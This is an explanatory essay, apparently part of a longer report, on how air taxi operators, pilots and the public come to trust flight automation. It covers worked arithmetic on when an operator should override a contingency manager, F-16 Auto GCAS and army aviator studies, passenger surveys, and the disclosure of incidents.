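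Reliance is what a person does, such as letting the software fly to the site it has chosen. An operator who distrusts the software may still rely on it because there is no time to do anything else. Trustworthiness is a property of the automation and depends on how well it works, so a passenger's trust in an untested aircraft does not make the aircraft safer.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A contingency manager may choose well among known vertiports in calm air but badly when flying among towers in gusty wind, so an operator should trust it more in the first situation. Trust should also be specific to each function, since an operator might have good reason to trust the software's battery estimate but not its ability to detect people on a landing pad.

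In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (over-reliance), which is depending on it when it is not good enough for the task, from disuse (under-reliance), which is ignoring it or switching it off when it would have helped. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on air safety, links a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 American servicemen to reluctance to use automation.

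### When an operator should override

Suppose a contingency manager chooses a bad plan in 1% of contingencies. The operator suspects an error in 80% of those cases, but also in 10% of cases where the plan is good. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

In 10,000 contingencies, the operator suspects 80 of the 100 bad plans and 990 of the 9,900 good ones.

chance that a suspicion is right = 80 ÷ (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%

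The operator notices most errors, but about 12 out of every 13 plans they suspect are good, because good plans are so much more common than bad ones.

A suspicion that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on if ignoring it could be disastrous. Suppose a bad plan leads to a crash half the time and a good plan never does, while the operator's own plan leads to a crash one time in 20. Overriding is then the better choice if:

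chance that the suspicion is right × 0.5 > 0.05

An operator should override the automation on a suspicion only if such suspicions are right more than 10% of the time, so an operator whose suspicions are right 7.5% of the time should leave it alone. The table compares an operator who never overrides with one who acts on every suspicion, and shows how the results change when one factor is varied.

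| Per 10,000 contingencies | Suspicions that are right | Crashes if the operator never overrides | Crashes if the operator acts on every suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7.5% | 50 | 64 |
| Better training: operator suspects 90% of bad plans and 5% of good ones | 15% | 50 | 34 |
| Better display: operator suspects only 2% of good plans | 29% | 50 | 24 |
| More skilled operator: own plan leads to a crash one time in 100 | 7.5% | 50 | 21 |
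| Less reliable automation: 5% of plans are bad | 30% | 250 | 118 |
| More reliable automation: 0.1% of plans are bad | 0.8% | 5 | 51 |

The more skilled operator has the same suspicions as the original one but does less harm when those suspicions are wrong. A veto that makes sense for an experienced pilot can therefore be dangerous for a novice.

Less reliable automation leads to more crashes overall, so it isn't preferable even though it makes suspicions more accurate. With the most reliable automation, about ten times as many crashes occur when operators use their veto as would occur if nobody used it. A manufacturer that keeps improving its software would eventually also have to restrict the veto or improve operators' judgement.

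The result also depends on how bad each mistake is. If a bad plan led to a crash 90% of the time, a suspicion would need to be right only 5.6% of the time to justify overriding, and the original operator should override. If a bad plan led to a crash only 10% of the time, the suspicion would need to be right half the time.

An operator can't do this arithmetic during a failure, but the operating company can do it beforehand and teach a simple rule, such as to override if there are people on the pad but not because the route looks odd. When there is time, a second opinion also helps. If a supervisor on the ground is as accurate as the operator and judges independently, a suspicion they share is right about 39% of the time. If both are looking at the same faulty reading, the second opinion adds little.

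### Why experience is a poor teacher

People usually learn how far to trust a machine by using it, but operators will seldom see a contingency manager at work. If contingencies arise once in 10,000 flight hours and an operator flies 1,000 hours a year, the operator will see about three in a 30-year career. The probability that the software handles all three correctly is 97% if it is wrong 1% of the time, and still 51% if it is wrong 20% of the time. Many operators of the worse software would therefore retire with as good an impression of it as if they had used the better one.

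Thousands of smooth flights may raise an operator's trust in the automation as a whole, even though the contingency manager has not had to handle a failure.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how trust in automation changed with the phase of flight in a two-seat airplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings from about 200 hours of tests and rated how much they had trusted the automation. Their trust grew slowly during cruise, where the automation consistently held its course more precisely than the pilot. During takeoff and landing, the test pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the automation.

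In this account, a person takes over when a task seems to require more trust than the person has. The reason can be something other than safety. For example, the pilot sometimes took over on the ground because the automation taxied too gently. In some test maneuvers, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying the aircraft themselves, although they knew the automation had finer control.

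The study is a useful source of ideas, but its participants rated their trust long after the flights, and several of the researchers worked for Ribbit, the company that built the automation. No published experiment appears to have measured how much lightly trained air taxi operators trust a contingency manager, so the closest evidence comes from professionals like the participants in this study.

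### Practice, confidence displays and explanations

A simulator can show an operator more contingencies in a day than they would see in a career, but it can also mislead them about how often the automation fails. If an instructor makes the software choose a bad plan in a third of the sessions, the operator in the earlier example will find that 80% of their suspicions are right, compared with only 7.5% in service. An operator who has never seen the software fail may instead accept its plans without question. Instructors therefore need to include failures and explain how rare they are.

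The software could display an estimate of how likely each plan is to succeed. This helps only if the estimates are accurate, so that about nine in ten plans marked "90%" succeed. Engineers can check this in simulation for the failures they have modelled. If something happens that the model leaves out, the software may display a high estimate for a bad plan, making the operator less likely to question it.

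An explanation gives the operator something specific to check. "Vertiport rejected: pad occupied" is more useful than a map with a new route, because an operator who can see that the pad has just become free knows what the software has missed. But a plausible explanation based on a false reading could persuade an operator who would otherwise have been rightly suspicious. Sagirli, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility*, argue that highly automated aircraft must explain their actions, but warn that a poorly designed system can encourage over-reliance.

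Software is harder to explain when it changes as it learns. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a display built for software that compares three position sensors and warns the pilot when one seems unreliable. The software always warns about large errors and never about very small ones. For errors in between, it learns when to warn based on which warnings the pilot accepts or rejects. A bar on the display shows what it has learned, with red for errors that will trigger a warning and green for those that won't.

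Ganeriwala and colleagues built on a pilot-and-copilot team that Bhattacharyya and colleagues had verified with a proof that depended on the pilot answering every alert. When they modelled a pilot who does not answer, they found that the aircraft could keep using an unreliable sensor while a good one was available. In their simulation, the software can change sensors itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds.

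The learning experiments used a script with fixed preferences in place of a human pilot. The tests show that the software can learn and display such preferences, but nobody measured whether the display improves a person's trust.

Software that learns from the operator can also learn poor preferences. One of the listed preferences is to be warned about a moderate satellite navigation error but not a larger one, which makes little sense. A lightly trained operator might have equally poor preferences, and one who dismisses warnings while busy with other work would teach the software to stop giving them.

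### How F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

Most research on trust in automation takes place in laboratories, but Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 up just before it would hit the ground, let researchers study pilots whose lives depended on the system. Pilots can switch it off, so it would have saved few of them if they had distrusted it. According to ASASI, pilots resisted it fiercely at first. Researchers sampled about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018, according to slides published by the National Academies.

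Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about false alarms. The designers had taken unusual care to define what counted as a false alarm. To do this, they had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

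The designers used these flights to work out how late the software had to act to avoid annoying pilots. For example, if pilots normally pulled up 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, the software could act within those 1.5 seconds without interfering.

The test pilots also trusted Auto GCAS because it flew the maneuver they had learned in training and because they had seen it work. Two arrow-shaped marks on the display move towards each other as an automatic pull-up approaches, so the pilots knew when to expect one.

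Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use these marks to fly closer to the ground, or come to believe that the system would always save them. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of field study. They found some support for the first concern, as the marks could change how pilots flew on operations. Overall, though, they judged that pilots trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. Pilots tended to blame its faults on hardware and gave it credit for the lives it had saved.

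The finding about false alarms probably applies to air taxis, because an operator who has cancelled several needless diversions will be quick to cancel the next one. The other reasons for trust are harder to reproduce. An F-16 pilot can judge an automatic pull-up because he knows what a good one feels like, but a novice who has never planned a diversion has no similar way to judge the software's choice. An air taxi company also can't wait for a series of rescues to convince its operators to trust the software.

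### What pilots say and what they do

Interviews and questionnaires measure how much people say they trust automation, which may not predict how they use it. Ranes and colleagues tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flying hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, answering radio messages, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of them to automation that was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others.

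Neither the aviators' general willingness to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They used it about equally at both levels of reliability. The type of task mattered more. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but radio messages in only 25. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high.

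Scores were higher with greater use of automation, but the pilots did not feel less busy, perhaps because they kept checking what the automation was doing.

With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to notice whether automation is right 70% or 90% of the time. Still, an air taxi company should record what its operators do in the simulator when the software is right and when it is wrong, rather than take a good score on a trust questionnaire as proof that they will intervene at the right times.

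A supervisor of several aircraft also has to decide whether a fault in one is a reason to distrust the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a "pull-down effect", in which an unreliable drone lowers pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and describing them as having different capabilities did not significantly change the pilots' ratings.

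It would be a mistake for a supervisor to distrust a whole fleet of air taxis because one had a broken sensor, but it would be sensible if one had chosen a bad landing site because of a software error, since the others run the same software. A useful alert would therefore show the supervisor which kind of fault has occurred.

### Surveys of passengers and residents

The best-known European survey is EASA's *Study on the societal acceptance of Urban Air Mobility in Europe* (2021), which the consultancy McKinsey carried out. eVTOL Insights' *EASA reveals results of first study conducted on public acceptance* describes the sample. In the United States, Ison's *Consumer Willingness to Fly on Advanced Air Mobility* used an established questionnaire on willingness to fly. AVweb's *Honeywell Survey Looks Good for eVTOL Market* (March 2025) covers a survey of American fliers by Honeywell, which supplies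 equipment to eVTOL makers.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, 2021 | 4,000 residents of six urban areas | Likelihood of trying an air taxi | 49% likely, 51% unlikely |
| Ison | 975 people in the United States, online | Willingness to fly on an eVTOL | Most interested, but planning to wait a few months after services start |
| Honeywell, reported by AVweb in 2025 | US fliers | Comfort with electric air taxis | 67% of those who fly more than ten times a year; 65% of millennials |

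Honeywell's percentages are higher than EASA's, but this doesn't mean that trust rose between 2021 and 2025. Honeywell's 67% comes from people who already fly often, and Honeywell has an interest in the result. Feeling comfortable with an aircraft is also a weaker commitment than expecting to use it.

EASA's figures vary with the question. *Urban air mobility* reports that 83% of respondents had a positive first reaction to the general idea, and 64% were ready to try drones. People may like the idea of drones carrying medicine without wanting to ride in an air taxi.

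In Future Flight Social's *Future Flight Survey 2024 Report* (2024), British respondents generally thought that the benefits of drones, eVTOLs and other new aircraft outweighed the drawbacks. But they were more likely to see benefits in remote and rural areas than in cities, where companies expect most of their customers. Their main concerns included cyber security, safety, privacy, wildlife, crowded skies and the possibility that only the rich would benefit.

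The British government wants routine air taxi flights with a pilot on board by 2028, according to the University of Birmingham's *Rethinking the Skies* (2026). The university worked with the Department for Transport from 2021 to March 2026 to find out what the public wants from these services.

Air taxi companies need only a small share of the public as customers. For example, 100 aircraft that each make 20 trips a day with three passengers would carry 6,000 people a day, or 0.2% of a city of 3 million. The 51% of respondents in EASA's survey who were unlikely to try an air taxi therefore matter more as residents than as lost customers. They may live under a route they would never use, and they can vote for a council that opposes the vertiport.

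### With a pilot on board, on the ground or not at all

Most surveys of air taxis are a poor guide to attitudes toward flights without a pilot. EASA describes urban air mobility as flights with or without a pilot on board, so its 49% figure does not measure how many people would fly without one. In McKinsey's *Up in the air*, more than 60% of respondents across several countries named safety as their main concern. Many seemed especially worried about autonomous flight, though some were nervous about small aircraft even with a pilot.

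In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the Swiss bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to fly in a pilotless airliner and 17% said they were likely to. This is only a rough comparison for air taxis, because their trips are much shorter, and attitudes may have changed as people have become more used to self-driving cars.

There is less evidence about remote pilots, and people's answers may depend on what they imagine. Some may picture a pilot who can do everything from the ground that an onboard pilot can, while others may immediately think of a broken data link.

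A fair test would describe the same 20-minute trip to randomly chosen groups and change only who or what is in charge. One group would read about a pilot on board, another about a remote pilot and a third about software alone. A fourth should read about a supervisor overseeing three aircraft, because companies expect most of their wage savings to come from that arrangement.

Better information inside the cabin might replace some of the missing reassurance. In a simulator experiment with 34 people, summarized by Sagirli and colleagues, passengers trusted an eVTOL more when a display showed its movements and the hazards it had detected. The experiment did not test whether the display brought their trust closer to the aircraft's actual reliability. This limits the finding, because a display that hid the hazards might also have reassured some passengers.

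What people say about an imaginary flight is weak evidence of what they will do at a vertiport, where price, weather and other people's behaviour also affect the decision. EHang's more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei show that some people will board. But people who go to a trial site for the experience are probably more adventurous than commuters, and the count leaves out everyone who stayed away.

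Many of Ison's respondents planned to wait a few months before flying, but they would learn little about safety in that time. A new service flying 50,000 hours a year would fly 12,500 hours in three months. Even with no crashes in that period, the true rate could still be as high as one crash in about 4,200 hours, or one in 12,500 twenty-minute trips. Few passengers would board if they knew the risk was that high. They would learn much more about delays, noise and whether other people seemed to enjoy the trip.

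### Campaigns and disclosure

Companies that need customers and permits have good reason to seek public trust. Critics can object that advertising and demonstration flights change public attitudes without making the aircraft safer. If trust grows faster than the evidence of safety, passengers accept a risk they don't know about, and residents may agree to flights they would otherwise have opposed.

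Garmin Autoland's first real emergency landing shows how quickly trust can grow. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told The Air Current that people build a certain level of trust only by seeing things work as intended. She expected the landing to do much to make such systems seem normal. She is probably right about how people react, even though one success is little evidence of reliability.

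Too little trust is also dangerous. F-16 pilots resisted a system that has since saved at least 13 of them. The aircraft maker Cirrus met similar doubts in 1998 when it introduced a parachute that lowers a whole airplane to the ground. Cirrus credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since its first real use in 2002, and The Air Current reports that using it has become normal. Explaining good evidence to doubtful pilots earlier might have saved more lives.

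Companies can help people base their trust on evidence by publishing failures as well as successes. For a contingency manager, the record should include flight hours, every contingency, the plan the software chose, whether anyone overrode it, and what happened. The public could then see if the software performs badly. The company should also explain that a short record, such as 20 good plans in 20 contingencies, proves little.

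A company that chooses which of its own incidents to report, and how to interpret them, will be tempted to leave out the embarrassing ones. In October 2023 a Cruise self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Wang and colleagues mention the incident as an example of how trust can change. The suspected concealment probably damaged trust as much as the accident did, because it gave people a reason to doubt everything else the company had said about safety.

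Independent reviewers with access to the original data could check a company's account. Topcu and colleagues proposed a network of research institutes that would, among other things, give the public and policymakers objective information about autonomous systems. They also noted that companies can't deploy these systems widely without assurance that they are safe, but complete assurance is impossible until the systems are in wide use. Independent reviewers could help with this problem, and a public record of early flights would help regulators decide when a service may expand.

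A company that discloses every minor alert will look worse than one that discloses only accidents, so regulators would have to require the same reports from everyone. The number of incidents will also rise as a fleet grows, even if each flight becomes safer, so companies should publish rates as well as totals. Operators may hide their mistakes if reporting them could get them fired. American pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA rather than the FAA, and air taxi operators and supervisors would need similar protection.

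Residents need information that a passenger might not ask for, such as how many flights will pass over their street, how likely a crash there is, and whether the software would pick a river or a park for an emergency landing. A passenger who dislikes the answers can take a train instead, but residents can act on the answers only if they get them before the city approves the route.
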